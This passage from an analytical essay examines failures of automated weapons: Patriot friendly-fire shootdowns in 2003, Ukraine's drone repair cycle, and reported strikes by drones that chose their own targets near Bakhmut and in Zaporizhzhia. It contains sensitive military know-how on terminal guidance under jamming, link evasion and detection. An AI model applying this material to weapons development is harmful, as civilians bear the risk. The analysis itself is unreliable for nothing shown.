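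The rates also leave out what Patriot achieved. None of the nine missiles it engaged killed anyone or caused damage. Nobody knows how many people they would otherwise have killed, but a single Scud had killed 28 soldiers in 1991. The board could reasonably call the missile defence "a substantial success" while army investigators called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable.

### People as a safeguard

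Scharre calls a person who must authorise each attack a "natural fail-safe", mainly because that person can limit the damage after a first failure. In 2003 one person approved the shot at the Tornado, and another gave the order that released the shot at the F/A-18. These cases don't refute Scharre, but commanders' first attempt to limit the damage failed.

The second attempt to prevent further shootdowns worked. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the war. Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks. At that rate, they would have shot down about two more in the remaining 16 days, though two events are too few for a reliable forecast. Senior officers, rather than the operators watching the screens,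 prevented another shootdown by changing the rules.

Getting permission to fire often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows, so this correction was almost equivalent to withdrawing Patriot altogether. It did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but if Iraq had, the rule might have kept Patriot from intercepting them.

The operators had little chance to limit the damage because Patriot made two different mistakes ten days apart, rather than attacking one wrong target after another, and each mistake killed people within about a minute. Even an operator who understood the first mistake as soon as the missile hit could not have prevented the second, which began with a different kind of false target in a different place.

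The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's actions. Hawley agrees that people must be able to overrule Patriot, but doubts that putting someone at the console achieves this. He thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. When the commander of the army's air-defence centre asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that more technology does not reduce the expertise they need. He still accepts the automatic mode for an attack by many missiles at once, which could overwhelm human operators.

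The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for every aircraft to confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered all types of IFF failure. The US Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's identifications. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. But a year later Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that crews moved on before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when the testers departed from the script.

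### Later friendly fire

Automation played a part in at least one later case, though a person again decided to fire. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived, and a second missile passed just behind another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises a navy investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on duty did not know it was down. The navy traced the problem partly to software that affected ships across the fleet, and had spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis by December 2025. Investigators also blamed poor training and concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given the information he had. In the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti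 forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays initial reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles. If so, this was not a repeat of the Patriot failures. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The reports on these two incidents in the Iran war give no evidence that automation was to blame.

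## Drones in Ukraine and repair at the front

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, senior officers prevented more friendly fire by restricting the weapon's use. Ukrainian drone units have kept changing their weapons throughout a much longer war, and are the strongest evidence that a force can adapt while it fights.

Ukrainian forces have had many chances to learn from using drones. KSE Institute (2025), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, reported that drones were engaging 80 to 85 per cent of front-line targets and had made at least 215,000 strikes that summer. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day.

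Pilots in Ukraine fly the drones by video and choose the targets, apart from a few reported cases in which drones attacked with no operator. The Ukrainian record is therefore only indirect evidence about how autonomous weapons fail, but it is good evidence about how fast soldiers and engineers can correct a weapon.

### From the front to the workshop and back

Small workshops design and build the drones, and technicians near the front rework them extensively before units use them in combat. The workshops then use what the units learn to improve the next batch. This system produces very rapid innovation but takes extra time and duplicates effort, according to *Ukraine's New Look Defense Industrial Base* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026), a blog post by one of three researchers who described the system in *Foreign Policy*.

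Some of the information travels by word of mouth. A pilot whose video feed turns to static knows at once that something is wrong and can tell the manufacturer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Tymochko, a member of a foundation that helped develop interceptor drones, who considered it essential that engineers hear quickly about the results of battlefield tests.

Footage is the other source. Ukraine's defence ministry has a dataset of more than two million hours of drone video, with millions of labelled military objects, according to Smith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. The ministry can select relevant parts and let companies train their software on them in a protected environment. The March 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets,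 partly because they can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes camouflage or decoys.

Fixes are also easier to distribute than they were for Patriot or the Mark 14 torpedo. An attack drone usually flies once, so the army is always replacing its stock. If a unit holds two weeks' supply and the maker corrects the next delivery, the unit will use up the faulty drones in two weeks without a recall.

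Several sources give times for parts of this cycle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes two researchers who wrote that a product could go from prototype to the front "within weeks". The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's War Transforms Ukraine into a World-Leading Military Producer* gives the example of Maxon Systems, a start-up that makes interceptors.

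| Stage | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official testing and approval of an unmanned system | One to two years before 2022, now as little as two weeks | Steckler |
| Testing a company's prototype | Within a month | Jamestown Foundation |
| From founding Maxon Systems to using its interceptor in combat | Seven months | Jamestown Foundation |
| Fitting one company's targeting kit to a new type of drone | Several weeks to a month | CSIS |

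These times are far shorter than the 21 months the US Navy needed to fix the Mark 14, but they are mostly for new products, and none measures how long a correction took. "As little as two weeks" is also a best case, and such a quick approval leaves little time for regression testing.

The duplicated effort may at least make a single fault less likely to disable every drone, because many workshops build different designs. That protection weakens as companies sell the same guidance module for many types of drone, because a fault in the module's software then affects every type that uses it.

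Quick retraining can also introduce new faults. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, in which engineers trained the software on crash data and it learned to swerve so hard that it crashed more often. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that tuning a system for one place can make it worse in others, and that such failures are hard to detect because people can't fully inspect how the model reaches its answers.

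### Why makers automated the last part of the flight

Jamming drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable targets with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger equipment to jam wider areas. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes ten seconds to cross the last 250 metres. If the jammer cuts the link then, the pilot can't make the final corrections, and the drone will probably miss.

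A hill or building can also block the signal as the drone descends, and the picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 to 42 metres. Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones.

Makers responded by automating the approach. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and confirms it. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. The weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person has approved the attack. But if jamming has cut the link, that person can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target.

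CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If each drone succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a unit needs on average

1/p drones for each hit

A unit would need five to ten drones per target at the old rates and fewer than two at the new ones. This is consistent with CSIS's finding that units at the front needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

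The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. CSIS based its study on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not controlled trials. The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the guidance, so their rate would only roughly double. Units may also save the better drones for clear days, when any drone is more likely to hit. Steckler was still citing the same figures in August 2026.

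"Success" is a loose term here, too. Soldiers expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which usually means that it hits the tank or trench but not necessarily the weakest point. That is good enough in an open field, but in a village the same margin could put the explosion inside a home.

There is less evidence about poor conditions. CSIS reports that fog, rain, snow and darkness can greatly reduce what ordinary and infrared cameras detect, and that dense urban areas often confuse both the software and well-trained operators. The range at which drones can recognise and lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. Even by these favourable figures, drones in typical combat conditions have half the range they have in the best conditions.

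A small drone also can't carry a large computer, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Larger, more expensive aircraft can carry better computers and more sensors, but they are harder to treat as expendable.

Independent observers have been more cautious than the makers. The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (April 2026), a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said drones had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target and guiding the final approach, but were not fully independent. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests the software could not replace them.

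Many units avoid jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which unroll a thin cable behind them as they fly. There is no radio link to jam, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. These drones now make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate the last part of the flight, but they can also use a cable to keep a pilot in control.

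### Western systems that disappointed

Skydio, an American company, built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements were written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy did little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and when Ukrainian forces flew it against Russian jammers in 2022, it lost contact and range. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned this would happen. If so, the failure was foreseen. The drone met its requirements, but they were unsuited to a war with Russian jamming.

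Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a later drone, the X10D. Skydio says the X10D resists jamming and can navigate without GPS at heights of up to 300 metres, compared with 30 metres for earlier versions of the technology. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, which is evidence of demand but not of how well they work. The X2's fault was clear within months, but Skydio's remedy was a new aircraft, which took much longer than a software update would have.

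The Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, is an attack drone that can circle before it dives. Steckler writes that it performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for the sophisticated jamming there. It costs roughly $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

Weapons buyers in one military do not automatically learn of faults that another has found in combat, and the United States kept buying the Switchblade. Replicator, a Pentagon programme, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then, most of them Switchblades. Two officials who had worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for its poor results, and Steckler thinks the officers who chose the aircraft may have lacked technical expertise.

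Other American firms did better once they developed and tested their products in Ukraine. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, have supplied interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions there.

An enemy can quickly make an effective weapon unreliable, as happened with GPS-guided artillery shells in Ukraine. People choose the target and enter its coordinates, and the shell steers itself there using satellite signals. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. That drop means a crew would need about 17 shells per hit on average, up from between one and two. The shell had not changed, and its earlier test results were still accurate for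 use without jamming.

### A fix that expired

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range drones that explode on impact. Ukraine's cheapest defence against them was the interceptor, a small drone that chases and destroys Shaheds. Tymochko said interceptors became useful once they could fly faster than 200 kilometres an hour.

By the spring of 2026 the interceptors were working on a large scale. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that the interceptors' combat flights rose by nearly 55 per cent between February and March, and that they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, and then its attacks declined.

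In June Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones, and in July about 1,500. The share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for not anticipating the change. Makers had also been too confident. Eight Ukrainian companies had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready, but combat showed that they were not (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*).

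The fastest interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, too slow to catch jet drones. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes a crew near Kyiv watching a jet drone appear on a tablet and pass out of reach moments later. Ukraine already had prototypes that had hit jet drones, but manufacturers said building enough of them and training the pilots could take up to six months, while the attacks were killing people almost every day.

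Ukraine's defence against jet drones recovered. In late September it was shooting down 55 per cent of them, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). A month later, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026) put the rate for the Geran-4 at nearly 60 per cent, and at 80 per cent in some attacks. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a rate of 77 per cent for one week in late November. These figures come from Ukrainian officials and may not cover the same drones or comparable periods. Fighter aircraft and mobile gun crews also contributed, so the recovery was not due to the interceptors alone.

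A higher interception rate did not necessarily mean that fewer drones got through. In that November week, 255 jet drones were not shot down. If they were 23 per cent of the total, Russia had launched about 1,100. In July it had launched about 340 a week, so even if Ukraine had stopped only a quarter of them, about 255 would have got through. Russia can respond to a repair by changing its drones or by sending more of them. Zoria reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

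The value of a repair therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as on how soon it arrives. If each fix takes R months to reach the front and then works for L months before the enemy gets around it, the army has a working defence for this share of the time:

L / (R + L)

If every fix lasts three months, an army that needs one month to field each fix has a working defence three-quarters of the time. An army that needs six months has one only a third of the time, even if it repairs every fault it finds.

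An ally can also disrupt a military's efforts to fix its weapons. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services in the autumn exposed how much Ukraine relied on them, just as its interception rates were improving.

### The failures that nobody counts

The repair cycle works well on failures that are easy to notice, because the people affected can report them to the weapons' manufacturers. The jet drones were impossible to overlook because they exploded in Kyiv. Pilots know when they have lost a drone, and commanders know when a tank is still moving.

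If a drone attacks a civilian behind Russian lines by mistake, Ukrainian units may never find out. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the 215,000 strikes in the summer of 2025 hit someone the pilot should not have attacked. Those 215 strikes would hardly affect the success rate, and some would even raise it, because the drone reached the target the pilot had marked.

Friendly fire is easier to notice, and Steckler says it is rife at the front, though he gives no count. Ukrainian commanders follow the fighting through Delta, a system that combines drone video with other battlefield data. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, describe screens that use green frames for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two are hard to tell apart. An orange frame can make an officer pause before ordering an attack. An autonomous weapon would need an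 equivalent warning and would have to hold fire whenever it appeared.

Cheap drones also make failure easier to accept. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of fielding equipment that fails, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is a sensible policy for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, carries one small warhead and has many substitutes.

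The soldier was also talking about drones that fail by missing their targets. If 15 per cent of ordinary drone flights succeed, the other 85 per cent mostly waste money and the pilot's time. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target would attack the wrong thing. Steckler praises Ukraine's approach only for cheap weapons that people operate, and argues that more autonomous weapons need stricter testing because their failures matter more.

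### Could the United States repair weapons this fast?

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of obstacles to the spread of AI in the American military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Several of these would slow the repair of a faulty weapon. He draws on interviews and his own service, so his cases illustrate the obstacles but don't measure them.

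The first difficulty is getting bad news to the people in charge. From 2014 the army paired its Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without it. But junior leaders had few ways to report such problems, and the army rewarded commitment to the pairing, which was part of the reason it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021. The army kept the programme until 2025.

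Collecting data is another weak point. Ukraine's drone makers can retrain their software because somebody has saved and labelled the footage. An official on the navy's AI task force said the service captured "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produced, and the manager of an army AI project said in 2024 that the army's data was scattered and unlabelled.

Testing can take years. The navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent need, and it flew a year later but was not ready for operations until 2019. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the navy decided to give up the aircraft. Steckler would let users test cheap drones in the field, but he does not conclude that the military should test less. For complex weapons, he wants better ranges and more staff, including specialists who try to fool the weapons as an enemy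 would.

The United States can sometimes move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps only fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Shahed. Less than a year later, LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran. Ukraine's commanders were sometimes slow. They initially resisted small piloted drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because the drones seemed too primitive, but changed their minds when the front-line need became obvious.

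Steckler thinks a major war would probably remove much of the political and bureaucratic resistance, but that it would not quickly produce factories or trained technicians. American drone makers can't freely use the cheap Chinese parts on which Ukraine and Russia still partly depend. The United States also usually fights far from home, without the threat to its survival that pushed Ukraine to change.

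Even a finished update may not be installed. A defence official told Steckler that the captain of an American warship postponed installing an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about using it in combat.

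## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews can repair their drones quickly because pilots see most failures as they happen. But in two reported attacks, one by each side, the drones had no pilot and sent back no video. Ukraine reportedly tested ten such drones near Bakhmut in 2024, killing at least two Russian soldiers. In July 2026, according to Ukrainian officials, a Russian drone that chose its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

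### The test near Bakhmut

The public account of the Ukrainian test comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He described it to *New Scientist* at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked without a pilot. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

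*New Scientist* published his account on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The article adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because Ukraine officially says it doesn't field such weapons. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

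Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change those rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that need a person only at the last step. But his story could embarrass his government, so he is unlikely to have told it only to promote his work.

Nobody could watch the attack, and nobody appears to have published its exact date, the names of the dead or the footage from the later inspection. That footage could show the damage, but not which drone caused it or whether a dead soldier had been trying to surrender. If the two soldiers were in the truck, one drone could have hit the truck and both of them, and the other nine could have failed. Another weapon might also have done some of the damage, since this was an active front.

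The test is also weak evidence of how well the software recognised targets. The drones were instructed to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). A weapon with that instruction doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, or Russians from Ukrainians. The safety of anyone other than the intended targets depended on whether the people who chose the area knew who was in it.

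One academic told *New Scientist* that the test must have shown that militaries fight better with people in the loop. That might be why Ukraine did not repeat the test, but the rules against it might also be the reason.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's Molniya is a small attack aircraft made of plywood and other cheap parts. It normally needs a remote pilot and a radio link. On 3 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using a version that needs neither on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

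Three days later about six Molniyas flew towards the city, one of them heading for a petrol station. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

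Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, so the claim that the drone chose its own target depends on what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of this and other Molniyas.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drone | It could have flown to fixed coordinates |
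| A camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | It could have used them only to navigate |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | It found its way by comparing them with the ground below | Navigation does not require it to choose a target |
| Code listing kinds of objects to recognise and attack | The software could look for propane tanks | The code does not show what it chose on this flight |

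The code is much better evidence of target selection than the Jetson computer, which a drone can also use to navigate. DroneXL argues that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have no use for a Jetson, but the same article describes another Russian drone, the V2U, using one to navigate by terrain when jamming blocked its satellite signals.

Two news reports appear to differ on which drone's code the investigators read. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials who said that the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted and that experts had examined its code. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency's summary of the same investigation, says the data came from drones that had not exploded, which would exclude the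 one that killed the three civilians. Officials showed reporters two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own.

If the code came from other drones, investigators have to assume that this one carried the same software. It probably did, since it was the same type, flew without a link like the others and attacked the same kind of place. But Russia was still testing the system, and an experimental drone may carry a different version from one launched the week before.

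### Wrong target, missed target or wrong place

A drone can kill bystanders because its software picked them or something near them as the target, because it picked the intended target but missed, or because its operators sent it to a place where any miss was likely to kill someone. The first problem calls for better recognition, the second for better flying, and the third for a different decision before launch.

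The Zaporizhzhia evidence supports a miss. By the Ukrainian account the drone was flying towards the petrol station when the building got in its way. Recognising a tank does not give a drone a clear path to it, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air to look for one. Its tightest turn has a radius of

r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle at which it banks. At 90 kilometres an hour and a bank of 45 degrees, r is about 64 metres. These are illustrative figures, not measurements of this Molniya, but an aircraft flying like that would have to start turning at least 64 metres before a long wall. If its software reacted only at 50 metres, it would crash even if it had identified everything correctly.

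There is little evidence that the software chose the wrong target. It could have mistaken something on the building for a tank, but the drone could also have crashed into the wall by accident, which would look much the same from the ground. Only a record of the drone's last seconds could show which happened, and none of these accounts mentions one.

The evidence that people sent the drone to a dangerous place is the strongest, because it does not depend on the code. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, counted 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29, according to KQ2's *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (2026). Those dates include 6 July, so three of the four dead were probably victims of this attack. Most of the strikes killed nobody, but after 33 casualties in 54 strikes, anyone planning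 another could expect people to be hurt. Kharchenko said the petrol stations had no military significance. If so, an accurate hit on the propane tanks would also have been an attack on a civilian site, and better software would only have made such an attack more reliable.

A pilot might have seen the people by the wall and turned away, or flown around the building and hit the tanks. But pilots also miss, and some deliberately attack civilians, so nobody can say whether the three would have survived an attack by a piloted drone.

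This drone may not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. If the operators chose one petrol station and the software only chose which tank to hit, the drone resembles the "fire and forget" missiles that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. Beskrestnov describes a much looser order in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). The drone is told to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse that looks like a given example, so the operator doesn't know which warehouse it will hit.

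### An earlier attack and the claims to be first

An attack in May 2025 is a better candidate for a wrong choice of target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays Beskrestnov's report that seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and dived at cars and people in a marketplace. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, they left a planned mission after detecting the crowd.

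The V2U's software recognises vehicles and human activity, so the drones may have done what their makers wanted when they attacked civilians. The attacks would be a serious failure if the makers had meant the drones to ignore civilians. A person may also have been involved. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July still contained modems for mobile-phone networks, which CSIS takes as a sign that they relied at least partly on operators. Versions without modems appeared in the autumn.

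News reports have called both the Bakhmut and the Zaporizhzhia attacks the first of their kind. Both claims can be true, because Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was referring only to civilians killed by a Russian autonomous drone, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). An older claim concerns Libya in 2020, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones reportedly attacked soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. United Nations experts wrote that such drones could attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had killed anyone without one.

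### What the launching side can learn

Unlike DARPA's X-62A, a Molniya never returns from a mission. It either destroys itself in the attack or fails and lands in Ukraine. If it has no data link, its makers learn only what someone can see from a distance or read in the news.

Suppose Russia launches 100 of these drones at petrol stations and later sees 30 fires. Ukraine may have shot down 60 drones while ten hit walls, or shot down ten while 60 hit walls. Russia would see the same 30 fires either way, but it should change the route in the first case and the software in the second. If some of the fires were at the wrong buildings, Russia would also overestimate how many drones hit their targets.

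Ukrainian investigators recovered nearly complete Russian drones that had failed to explode, with unencrypted computers on board. They could learn which targets the software was designed to detect, while Russia did not know where the drones had crashed. This evidence is biased, because drones that land intact may have failed in unusual ways.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the *New York Times* that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. The newspaper's report may have helped them, because anyone in Russia who read it could learn that the drone had failed to get around a building. It appeared on 24 August, seven weeks after the strike. But a force that is aiming at a city's petrol stations may not consider civilian deaths a mistake, and its engineers might correct the steering so that the next drone reaches the tanks.

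### Recorders and data links

A flight recorder helps only if its owners can recover it. On a one-way drone, it would give the enemy more information to use. Encryption would prevent that, but the owners still couldn't get the data back.

A more practical method is to fly the same software on an aircraft that returns. CSIS reports that Russia has a reconnaissance version of the V2U with extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for landing. An army could use such a drone to record every object that the software would have attacked, then have people check the list. This would expose wrong choices of target without killing anyone, though it would not expose failures in the final dive. The army would also give up a drone and a flight that it could have used for an attack, and the enemy may shoot the drone down before it returns.

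Armies can also send a second drone to look at the damage, as Ukraine reportedly did near Bakhmut, but it arrives too late to record what the first drone detected before the strike.

A data link could send back the missing pictures and perhaps let a person call off the attack. Russia already puts modems on some piloted Molniyas so they can work in a network, according to UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones*. But defenders can detect and jam a link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that they have to shoot down the version without an antenna, because it has no link to jam and no signal to detect.

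A drone could compromise by staying silent until its last few seconds and then sending a picture. Defenders would have little time to react, and jamming would cost the attacker the picture but not the target. The signal has to reach a receiver, though, and the curve of the Earth gets in the way. Over flat ground, a radio at a height of h metres can reach a receiver at ground level about

d ≈ 4.1 × √h kilometres

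away. That is 41 kilometres from a height of 100 metres, but only 13 from ten metres. Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front, so even on flat ground a drone would lose contact just before it hit a low target there. Buildings would block the signal sooner. The attacker would need a tall mast or another aircraft to relay the picture, and the defenders could attack those too.

### Limits on area and time

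Before launching a drone, operators set limits on where and how long it may search for targets, so the limits work without a communications link. They reduce the number of things the drone could hit by mistake, and the ICRC wants governments to require them.

A drone that flies at 90 kilometres an hour with a camera covering a strip 100 metres wide searches 1.5 square kilometres in ten minutes. If there are two civilian vehicles in each square kilometre, it will pass over three on average. If its search is limited to two minutes, it will pass over 0.6. But if military vehicles are spread in the same way, the limit also removes four-fifths of the chances to find one. The limit takes away most of the drone's value for a commander who is using it to find the enemy, but little for one who already knows where the enemy is.

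A time limit also leaves civilians less time to enter the area after someone has checked it. It is easier to enforce than a boundary on a map, because a timer works anywhere. To stay within a boundary, a drone without satellite navigation has to work out its own position correctly. If it matches the ground to the wrong stored picture, it may search the wrong area without reporting a fault.

Neither limit would have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia if it had covered only the search, because the operators had already narrowed the target to one petrol station and the drone crashed on the way there. The area free of civilians must also include the approach and a margin for misses. If the target zone has a radius of 50 metres and the drone may miss by another 200, the area that must be clear has a radius of 250 metres and is 25 times as large as the target zone.

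In most cities, nothing worth attacking has an empty circle of that size around it. An army that kept to that margin would have to use these drones mainly in open country and leave urban targets to weapons that a person can steer or call off. Its enemy could then protect its tanks from the drones by parking beside apartment blocks, which would put the residents at risk from other weapons.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that relying on decisions made before launch can also make it harder to assign criminal blame. Criminal law generally requires intent tied to a particular attack, but the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a kind of target, not a victim. A commander who sends a drone out of contact may therefore escape blame for deaths he did not foresee. Written limits would at least leave a record on his side of the front, which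 investigators could use to compare the area he approved with where the drone came down.
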